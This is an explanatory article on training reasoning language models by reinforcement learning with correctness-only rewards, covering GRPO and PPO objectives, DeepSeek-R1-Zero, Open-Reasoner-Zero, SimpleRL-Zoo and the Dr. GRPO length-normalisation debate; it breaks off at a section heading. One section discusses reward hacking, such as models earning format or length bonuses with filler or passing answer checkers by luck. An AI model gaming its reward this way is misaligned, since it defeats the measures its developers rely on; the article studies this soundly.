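# Response length and answer format in reasoning models trained on correctness alone

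## How a language model is trained on correct answers alone

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Since early 2025, many research groups have trained such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program marks each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. In the simplest version of the method, the mark depends only on the final answer, so neither length nor layout affects it. In most published runs, responses still grew longer during training and settled into a regular layout. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much of it a right-or-wrong mark can explain.

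### Base models and templates

Training of this kind starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens through the model and adjust it to give each actual next token a higher probability. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so it doesn't teach the model to prefer better answers. Most chat models next go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. Zero RL skips that stage and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

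A base model given only a question may continue with another question, as in an exam paper, instead of answering. Developers therefore put each question in a template, which is fixed text that makes an answer the natural continuation. One widely used template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before replying to a user, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. A second, written for the mathematics models in Alibaba's Qwen family, contains instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

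The template matters more for some models than for others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition mathematics questions and had another language model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The right template raised the answering rate of the Llama and DeepSeek models. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question with no template at all, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. Most open zero-RL projects start from Qwen2.5, so their models may already have been trained on questions with answers before reinforcement learning began.

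### Scoring a response

Given the template and the question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a token limit set by the developers. Because the draws are random, responses to the same question vary in both length and content.

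A program called the answer checker then extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with a reference answer. The correctness reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because the checker has to find the answer first, even this reward depends partly on layout. In Hu, Zhang and colleagues' *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), for instance, the checker reads only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer outside them receives 0. A response that reaches the token limit before stating an answer also receives 0.

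An auxiliary reward is any reward that developers add to the one for correctness. A format reward raises a response's score for following the prescribed layout, whether or not the answer is right. Other auxiliary terms penalise length or reward keeping to one language.

### One training step

For example, a group might contain four sampled responses to a single question. One is correct and has 200 tokens. The other three are wrong and have 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens. Real groups are larger, but the arithmetic is the same.

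The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. That mean serves as the baseline: it estimates how well the model currently does on this question, and the training software judges each response by how far it lies above or below it. The correct response lies 0.75 above and each wrong one 0.25 below. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind most of this work, then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

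$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433$$

The results are the advantages.

| Tokens | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 400 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 800 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1,600 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

(Software that divides by three instead of four inside the root gets a standard deviation of 0.5, and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. Nothing of substance changes.)

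The software now adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens in the correct response and lower the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. Every token in a response carries the same advantage. If the 1,600-token response contains 1,500 tokens of sound algebra and then an error, the update lowers the probability of both the algebra and the error. It takes many groups for a habit that tends to precede right answers to become more likely than one that does not.

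The advantages do not depend on the lengths, so swapping the 400 and the 1,600 would leave the last column unchanged. A correctness reward can favour long responses only if, within groups, they are correct more often than short ones. Here the shortest response is the correct one, so the reward favours shorter responses on this question.

If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A correct response gets more weight when fewer responses in the group are correct. For example, if only one response in a group of sixteen is correct, it has an advantage of +3.87, while each of the fifteen failures has −0.26.

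### The GRPO and PPO objectives

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They applied it to a model that had already gone through fine-tuning, and capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so growth in length had little room to show itself. The software maximises this quantity:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+L_2+\dots+L_G}{G}\right]$$

in which $L_i$, the contribution of a single response, is

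$$L_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *q* is a question, *G* is the number of responses in its group, and $o_i$ is the *i*-th response, which has $|o_i|$ tokens and reward $r_i$. Its *t*-th token is $o_{i,t}$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions and sampled groups. The model's adjustable parameters are θ. $\pi_\theta$ is a token's probability under their current values, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the values that produced the samples. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ therefore starts at 1 and changes as training raises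 or lowers the token's probability. $A_i$ is the advantage from the table.

The clip function keeps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced it to prevent very large updates. With ε at 0.2, a token in a correct response stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen to 1.2 times the old value, and a token in a wrong response stops once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, which makes it a lower bound on the unclipped objective. Because of this minimum, a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still gets its full correction.

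The last term is a leash. $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the model has moved from a reference model, whose token probability is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

The penalty is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β sets its strength. Liu and colleagues set β to zero. They reason that the penalty exists to keep a model within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker's accuracy isn't limited to such a range.

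PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, has nearly the same form, here as *DeepSeekMath* gives it:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

The symbols keep their meanings, but the advantage $A_t$ now varies from token to token. PPO doesn't take its baseline from the other responses in the group, as GRPO does. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. With Hu and colleagues' settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that point, and is then rescaled across the batch. Suppose the value model predicts 0.25 at the start of the correct response and 0.8 by its 150th token. Before rescaling, the early tokens get an advantage of 0.75 and the later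 ones 0.2, whereas GRPO gives all 200 tokens the same advantage.

PPO requires a second network, about the same size as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that this is difficult because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The paper also notes that PPO, as commonly used, subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token to keep the model close to a reference model. This penalty accumulates over a response and may hold down its length. GRPO keeps the KL penalty separate from the reward.

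The factor $1/|o_i|$ is the most disputed part of these formulas. Liu and colleagues write the PPO objective without it. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* cites *DeepSeekMath* for the GRPO algorithm, but its objective uses a single probability ratio for each whole response and does not divide by length. The formulas alone don't show which version the company used in its training code.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the question it left open

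DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. It trained the model from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO without fine-tuning it first. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The researchers sampled 8,192 responses at a time and made 16 successive updates from each batch, so the probability ratios could move away from 1.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its average response length also rose, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The company's researchers took these changes as evidence that the model had taught itself to think for longer, and described the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

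At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536, and they attribute a marked jump in both length and accuracy to the change. The word "wait" was rare until about step 8,000 and then became much more common. The higher limit contributed to the late growth in response length, but it doesn't explain the steady rise before step 8,200.

The section on reward design in *DeepSeek-R1* adds a format reward for placing the reasoning inside its tags, with the same weight as accuracy, although the introduction describes the reward as correctness alone. Suppose good format is worth one point in the four-response group. If all four responses follow the layout, the rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 1 and the mean rises to 1.25, but the advantages don't change because every response receives the same bonus. If only the 1,600-token response breaks the layout, the rewards are 2, 1, 1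 and 0, and the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two wrong answers that follow the layout are then no longer discouraged, and only the one that breaks it has a negative advantage. A format reward therefore affects the advantages only when some responses in a group follow the layout and others do not, which is likely to be early in training.

DeepSeek's results did not show whether the format term was necessary, since the template already included an instruction to use the tags. They also did not show why the responses grew longer. The reward, the token limit and the form of the loss were all possible causes, and DeepSeek published no run that separated their effects.

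Researchers have since taken three views. Hu and colleagues argue that a correctness reward is enough, and that a base model trained on it will adopt the format quickly and write longer responses as it improves. The SimpleRL-Zoo project also dropped format rewards, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows it, arguing that such rewards can hinder exploration. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth in length to the loss function, because dividing by $|o_i|$ reduces the penalty on long wrong responses. Other developers in practice treat correctness alone as insufficient and add other rewards or length controls. According to Wang and colleagues, the French company Mistral also rewarded its Magistral model for using its reasoning tags properly and keeping to the user's language.

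## The view that a correctness reward is enough

If a correctness reward makes responses longer by itself, the most likely reason is that longer attempts succeed more often. On a hard question, a response that works through every step or checks a result has more chances to avoid or fix a mistake than one that goes straight to an answer. Each update makes long attempts more common, and responses keep growing as long as the extra tokens improve accuracy, without a developer having to set a target length. Most of the evidence for this account comes from two open projects from early 2025, neither of which rewarded length or format.

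### Open-Reasoner-Zero

Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University trained the Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using PPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. At each step the model wrote 64 responses to each of 128 questions. The software then updated the model once on all 8,192 responses and updated the value model 12 times on the same batch. Because the model gets only one update per batch, every probability ratio still equals 1 when that update is computed, so PPO's clipping never takes effect.

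The full training set had about 57,000 questions, mostly mathematics from competitions and online forums, plus some computer-generated logic puzzles. The team left out proofs and other questions that a rule-based checker can't mark reliably. It also removed questions that a model nearly always or nearly never got right, because the model learns very little from them when their outcomes hardly vary.

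At all four model sizes, average reward and average response length rose together during training. The 32B model's length fluctuated noticeably as it rose, but its reward kept climbing. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also describes "step moments" in the 7B run, when accuracy and length on the test questions both jumped. The length increases were especially large on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reward and length on the training questions also jumped around step 680.

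One would expect response length and accuracy to jump together if the model found a longer way of working that worked better and training quickly made it more common. But the timing doesn't show that longer responses made the model more accurate, and Hu and colleagues wrote that they were still investigating the cause.

DeepSeek had trained its own model from the same 32B base, which allows a direct comparison. Hu and colleagues averaged their scores over 16 responses per question.

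| Benchmark | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 47.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.5 | 55.0 |

The results are effectively tied. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the 1.1-point gap there is about a third of a question. A tie is still enough for the argument, because DeepSeek's published recipe for R1-Zero included a format reward and Hu and colleagues matched the 32B result without one.

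Open-Reasoner-Zero also did so in about a tenth of the training steps, but step counts are a poor way to compare the two projects. Its 32B run lasted about 1,200 steps of 8,192 responses each, or nearly 10 million responses. DeepSeek used 512 responses per step for the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If it also used 512 for the 32B model, ten times as many steps would come to about 6 million responses. On that assumption, Open-Reasoner-Zero needed far fewer updates but more sampled responses.

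The last 100 steps of the 32B run used 13,000 difficult questions that the model had each answered correctly in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts. So even in this minimal recipe, the choice of questions steered training somewhat.

The smaller models scored much lower. On AIME 2024, the 7B model scored 17.9, the 1.5B model 3.5 and the 0.5B model 1.0. On the easier MATH500, they scored 81.4, 58.0 and 31.0. The same reward and much the same procedure thus produced very different levels of skill, depending on the base model.

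Whether a correctness reward was enough also depended on the algorithm. In the 7B setting it was enough with PPO, but when Hu and colleagues switched to GRPO, training broke down at around step 240. Rewards became unstable, and responses degenerated into repetitive text that ran to the token limit. The paper's explanation is that PPO's value model learns to predict less reward once a response starts repeating itself, which lowers the advantage of the repeated tokens. GRPO gives every token in a correct response the same credit, including repeated ones.

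### Why a simple reward might be harder to exploit

Hu and colleagues also claim that the simple reward is "not only sufficient but also optimal". They argue that a minimal design leaves no room for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the intended task.

Any added reward term gives the model another way to earn reward. Suppose all four responses to a question are wrong, but three follow the prescribed layout. With a correctness reward alone, the model would learn nothing from them. With an extra point for layout, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0. Under GRPO, the three responses that follow the layout get an advantage of +0.58 and the other gets −1.73. On questions the model can't yet solve, training would reinforce only layout. A bonus for length would be riskier, since the model could earn it with filler.

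A correctness reward depends on its checker, which can accept a lucky guess or a right number at the end of faulty algebra, so "no room" is too strong. Hu and colleagues plainly know this, since they removed the questions that rules mark badly. They also object to GRPO because it reinforces repetitive text when the answer happens to be right. The simple reward still leaves less to exploit, which is a good reason to prefer it when it works.

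Their ablations vary the data, the discounting and the KL term, but not the reward, so they didn't test the argument directly. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) partly tests it, but only for accuracy. It applied GRPO to Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning the model first, and compared a correctness reward alone with correctness combined with a reward for following a path through a knowledge graph, a similarity reward, or both.

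The model scored 65.0% before training. Rewarding correctness alone gave the highest score of the reward setups with 5,000 training examples (69.4%) and with about 24,700 (70.2%). With 10,000 examples it reached 67.6%, slightly below the 68.4% from combining all the rewards. The gaps are small, and correctness alone did worse with 10,000 examples than with 5,000, so chance may have affected the ranking. The extra rewards brought no consistent benefit in this comparison, which doesn't show whether the model exploited them.

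### SimpleRL-Zoo

The main Open-Reasoner-Zero runs all start from Qwen2.5, whose base models answered questions unusually readily before any reinforcement learning. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a correctness reward on ten base models. Six came from the Qwen2.5 family, including the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The others were Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-Small-24B.

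Each run used only about 8,000 problems, drawn from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems graded from level 1 to 5). Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B trained on GSM8K and level 1 of MATH. Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on levels 1 to 4, and the remaining six models on levels 3 to 5. The runs used GRPO and sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 questions at a time, with a token limit of 8,192 and a weak KL penalty. Zeng and colleagues left out format rewards because, in their tests, penalizing bad formatting harmed training.

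Accuracy rose in all ten models. The table shows eight of them before and after training, and its last column is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024, mean of 32 samples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 |
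| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 12.1 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 | 40.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 | 37.2 → 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 4.5 → 27.2 | 45.9 → 61.9 |

The weaker models gained most on grade-school problems and almost nothing on AIME. Only the stronger models improved much on hard competition questions. This fits the idea that a correctness reward can reinforce only what a model already gets right some of the time.

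The before-and-after comparison isn't quite even because, on most benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues had the base models always take the most likely next token but sampled at random from the trained models. This probably worked against the trained models. On AIME 2024, for instance, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.0 when it always took the most likely token and 4.5 with random sampling. The AIME column in the table uses random sampling for both the base and trained models.

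Length rose in nine of the ten models. After 80 training iterations, DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses had grown from around 300 tokens to over 1,200.

Average response length can also rise because a model fails to stop and runs on to the token limit. Zeng and colleagues therefore tracked the truncation rate (the share of responses cut off at the limit) and the stopped length (the average length of responses that ended on their own). In most models the truncation rate stayed below 5% while the stopped length climbed, so the growth was not just a result of responses running to the limit. Mistral-7B, however, had a high truncation rate and a fluctuating stopped length, and its responses contained incoherent text in a mixture of languages. It is one of the nine, but its growth is poor evidence that longer working helped.

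### The model that improved without writing more

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only model whose responses did not get longer. Its context window holds only about 4,000 tokens, including the question, compared with more than 8,000 for the other models, so beyond a certain length the reward favours finishing over further work. The average length rose and fell during training, mainly because the truncation rate did. The average length of responses that finished without being truncated stayed roughly flat, and a second run using PPO instead of GRPO gave the same result.

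Another reason, according to Zeng and colleagues, is that the model may have had little need for longer solutions because it already did well on MATH, the source of its training problems. They suggest that harder problems might lengthen its responses. This run combined a short context with easy data, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

The model's average score still rose by 22.3 points, the largest gain of the ten, so a correctness reward can evidently improve accuracy a great deal without lengthening responses. But part of the gain may reflect a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the accuracy of this base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zeng and colleagues used a prompt of that kind, so their starting score probably understates what the model could already do.

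Another test checked whether training had only made models more consistent at producing answers they could already find. The base and trained versions of Mistral-Small-24B made up to 128 attempts at each AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. If training only improved consistency, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows, but the trained model remained 13 to 30 points ahead.

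This is evidence for the view, but it comes from one model and two small benchmarks. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) cites contrary work by Yue and colleagues, who found that base models overtake their trained versions when given hundreds of attempts.

### How the results have held up

Both projects appeared at conferences in 2025, *SimpleRL-Zoo* at COLM and Open-Reasoner-Zero at NeurIPS. In the NeurIPS abstract, Hu and colleagues add that the recipe carries over to other training domains and model families without changes to the algorithm.

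The growth in length is easy to confirm from the released models. In October 2026, Yang compared Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B with its base model and found that it finished 65% of its responses within 2,000 tokens, down from 98% for the base. The extra length is therefore a disadvantage under a 2,000-token limit.

The accuracy gains outside mathematics are less secure. Zeng and colleagues report in SimpleRL-Zoo that training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 62.7 to 82.5. Hu and colleagues give 83.3 for the same base model before any training. The 20-point difference between the two base scores must come from how the teams prompted and scored the model. The trained model shows no gain over the higher base score.

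*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined one way such a gap can arise. Many scoring programs look for the final answer in a box, but a base model often states it in ordinary text. Lyu generated new responses from four released 7B SimpleRL models and their bases, then scored them with extractors copied from public code and with one that reads an answer in either place. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors disappeared when the responses were scored with the extractor that reads both.

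Lyu did not repeat Zeng and colleagues' evaluation, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to their MMLU figures. With extractors that read the box, the effect was close to zero on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both the base and the trained models box nearly all their answers. The effect therefore explains little of the mathematical gains, which matter most to this view.

Hu and colleagues' comparisons show signs of a similar problem. They tested DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another project had trained from the same base model. It matched their own model on AIME 2024, at 48.3, but scored 16.0 on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give about 25. Their scoring probably missed many of its answers, since Lyu found that DAPO-Qwen-32B rarely boxes an answer unless prompted to.

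### What the two projects leave uncontrolled

Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo show that base models can gain both accuracy and length with no reward for format or length. It is less clear that the information in the correctness reward caused these gains, because neither project reports a control run with the same model, data and loss but random rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* includes controls of that kind, with random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers. Both noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but they did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. If a reward that carries no information about correctness can raise a Qwen model's score, a rise under a correctness reward is weaker evidence for this view than it looks.

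The cause is disputed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the effect to test questions that leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B and draws the same conclusion. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), whose experiments include tasks with no sign of leaked data, concludes instead that such effects depend on how well the model's existing abilities suit the task.

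On either explanation, the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek runs in SimpleRL-Zoo are better evidence than the Qwen runs, which include all the headline results of Open-Reasoner-Zero. But they don't allow a clean comparison between model families. SimpleRL-Zoo matched the difficulty of the problems to each model, because training failed when the problems were too hard. It also used a simpler prompt for four of the weaker models, because the more complex one made their training unstable. Any difference in how Llama and Qwen2.5-7B develop could therefore come from the base model, the problems or the prompt. The correctness reward was enough in these runs only after the researchers found suitable problems and prompts.

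Critics attribute some of the growth in response length in other work to dividing each response's loss by its length. Neither paper's formula includes that division, so it is not an obvious explanation here. But neither project varied the loss while holding everything else fixed.

Later runs also suggest that growth in response length depends on more than the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the base model averaged 466 tokens per response on MATH500, and every version trained by reinforcement learning stayed between 433 and 557. This may be consistent with the idea that length grows where it helps, since longer attempts may not have been more accurate on those problems, but it means that the reward alone is not enough to predict growth.

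The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025), which applied zero RL to a model family other than Qwen, fits the idea more directly. It lists raising the token limit from 12,000 to 16,000 among the main reasons for a sizable improvement between two releases of its RL-Zero model.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter zero-RL project, is harder to reconcile with this view. Its reward includes a format term, so it doesn't test a correctness reward alone. But it tracked simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt, and found that those responses also kept getting longer, though extra tokens could hardly have improved their accuracy. This may be because the same parameters produce every response, so a habit that helps on hard questions may spread to easy ones. If so, a correctness reward could still start the growth, but the model would also write more on questions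 where the extra length doesn't help.

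## The view that the loss function lengthens responses

Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo did not vary the loss, so their results can't show whether it contributed to the growth in length. Liu and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, kept a correctness reward and changed the loss. They argued in March 2025 that the GRPO formula contains two divisions that should not be there, and that one of them, the division by response length, makes wrong responses longer as training goes on. If they are right, part of the growth that DeepSeek attributed to the model learning to think for longer came from how the software averages the loss. They called their corrected algorithm Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

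### Deriving the policy gradient

The goal of training is a high average reward. For a single question *q*, the average reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(o)$$

where the sum runs over every possible response *o*, and *R(o)* is its correctness reward. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ raises J fastest. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

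$$\nabla J=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(o)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses, so the software can estimate it by sampling some.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$$

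A longer response contributes more terms, and no step of the derivation divides by their number.

The baseline comes in next. Subtracting a number *b* that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The only purpose of a baseline is to make the estimate less noisy. GRPO uses the group's mean reward, which depends slightly on the response because it includes that response's own reward. Comparing each response with the mean of the others removes this dependence. In the four-response group from earlier, this gives +1 for the correct response and −1/3 for each wrong one, instead of +0.75 and −0.25. Every value grows by the same factor of 4/3, so adjusting the learning rate can cancel the difference.

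With the clipping restored for software that makes several updates from one batch, the objective is

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right],\qquad A_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

Neither the response length nor the group's standard deviation appears in it.

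In their code, Liu and colleagues divide the summed loss by a constant, such as the token limit. The choice of constant should matter little, because it rescales the gradient in the same way as multiplying every reward by the same factor. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that, without a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards this way leaves the updates of AdamW, the standard optimizer for this work, almost unchanged.

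### What the division does to each token

The table shows both algorithms applied to the group of four. It leaves out the constant divisor and the factor of 1/4 for the group average.

| Tokens | Answer | GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, per token | GRPO, whole response | Dr. GRPO, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | correct | +0.0087 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +150 |
| 400 | wrong | −0.0014 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −100 |
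| 800 | wrong | −0.0007 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −200 |
| 1,600 | wrong | −0.0004 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −400 |

Only the relative sizes within a column matter. Under GRPO, each token of the 1,600-token failure gets a quarter of the penalty on each token of the 400-token failure, while under Dr. GRPO the two penalties are equal. GRPO also divides the credit for a correct response by its length, which favors short ones. If the correct response had been 2,000 tokens long instead of 200, each of its tokens would have received a tenth of the credit.

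Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter article on these papers, suggests thinking about the token that ends a response. When responses are incorrect, GRPO discourages stopping after 400 tokens four times as strongly as stopping after 1,600. Among correct responses, it encourages stopping most strongly in the shortest ones.

With Dr. GRPO, a single long response can dominate the update, as the last column shows, so the estimate varies more from one sample to the next. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the change as a tradeoff that reduces bias but increases variance.

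### Why average length could go either way

Dividing by length changes what the model is learning to maximise. The derivation above works for any quantity that depends only on the response, and (R − b)/|o| is such a quantity. As Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows, it follows that for responses sampled from the current model and a fixed baseline,

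$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{|o|}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\right]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{|o|}\right]$$

The update therefore follows the gradient of (R − b)/length instead of the gradient of R. GRPO then uses the standard deviation to rescale the result for each question. With a baseline of 0.25, the value of (R − b)/length for a correct response is 0.00375 at 200 tokens and half that at 400. For a wrong response, it is −0.000625 at 400 tokens and −0.00016 at 1,600. The value is highest when correct responses are as short as possible and wrong ones are as long as possible.

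The two effects cancel on average if long and short responses are equally accurate. Let a(L) be the share of responses of length L that are correct. The average value of a response of that length is (a(L) − b)/L. When accuracy is the same at every length, a(L) equals the overall accuracy, which the baseline b estimates. The average value is then zero at every length, so the division by L does not make responses longer or shorter on average. If accuracy varies with length, the direction of the effect depends on how it varies.

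Other analyses find the same opposing effects. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives them for PPO's loss, in which wrong answers tend to lengthen responses and correct ones tend to shorten them. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts that responses shorten when accuracy is high and lengthen when it is low, but adds that the two contributions are generally balanced within a GRPO step, so the bias matters little there. This balance fits the algebra, because when correct responses are rare, each one has a larger advantage, which makes up for their small number.

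Wrong responses can still grow on their own if the model can detect partway through that it is likely to fail. If a response has started so badly that its answer will be wrong whatever comes next, it is worth −b/|o|, and only writing more can improve that. Under Dr. GRPO it would be worth −b at any length, so padding would gain nothing. This pressure exists only in groups with at least one correct response, since otherwise every advantage is zero.

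Fontana and colleagues point to an effect on the opening tokens that several responses share. If all four responses in the group begin with the same words, those words can't explain why one succeeded and three failed. With equal weights, their contributions cancel, because one is +0.75 and three are −0.25. Under GRPO the contributions sum to +0.0061, so the update makes the shared opening more likely, but only because the correct response happened to be short. If the correct response had been 1,600 tokens long and the wrong ones 200, 400 and 800, the sum would be −0.0040 and the opening would become less likely. Fontana and colleagues conclude that dividing by length implicitly favours shorter outputs, the opposite of the effect that Liu and colleagues emphasise.

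Dividing by response length can even lower accuracy. Schwab constructs a model with three possible responses: a wrong one of 100 steps with probability 0.1, a correct one of a single step with probability 0.1, and a correct one of 100 steps with probability 0.8. The division gives the one-step response so much credit that the long correct response loses probability, mostly to the one-step response but also slightly to the wrong one. In this example, accuracy falls only if the short correct response is more than about 33 times shorter than the others, an extreme gap for mathematics problems. Schwab also proves that a difference in average length between correct and wrong responses can't lower accuracy by itself; lengths must also vary among the correct responses or among the wrong ones. In another of his simulations, learning with the division lost reward at first but later overtook learning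 without it.

Removing the division doesn't make the loss favour short responses in general either. *Cliff* (2026) measures the net pressure on length by summing the advantages of all tokens in a group. When every token of a response carries the same advantage, this sum is positive if the correct responses are longer on average than the wrong ones, and negative if they are shorter. In the four-response group the sum is −550 under Dr. GRPO, so the loss favours shorter responses. It would favour longer responses on questions where long attempts succeed more often, and removing the division did lengthen responses in some later experiments.

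### The division by the standard deviation

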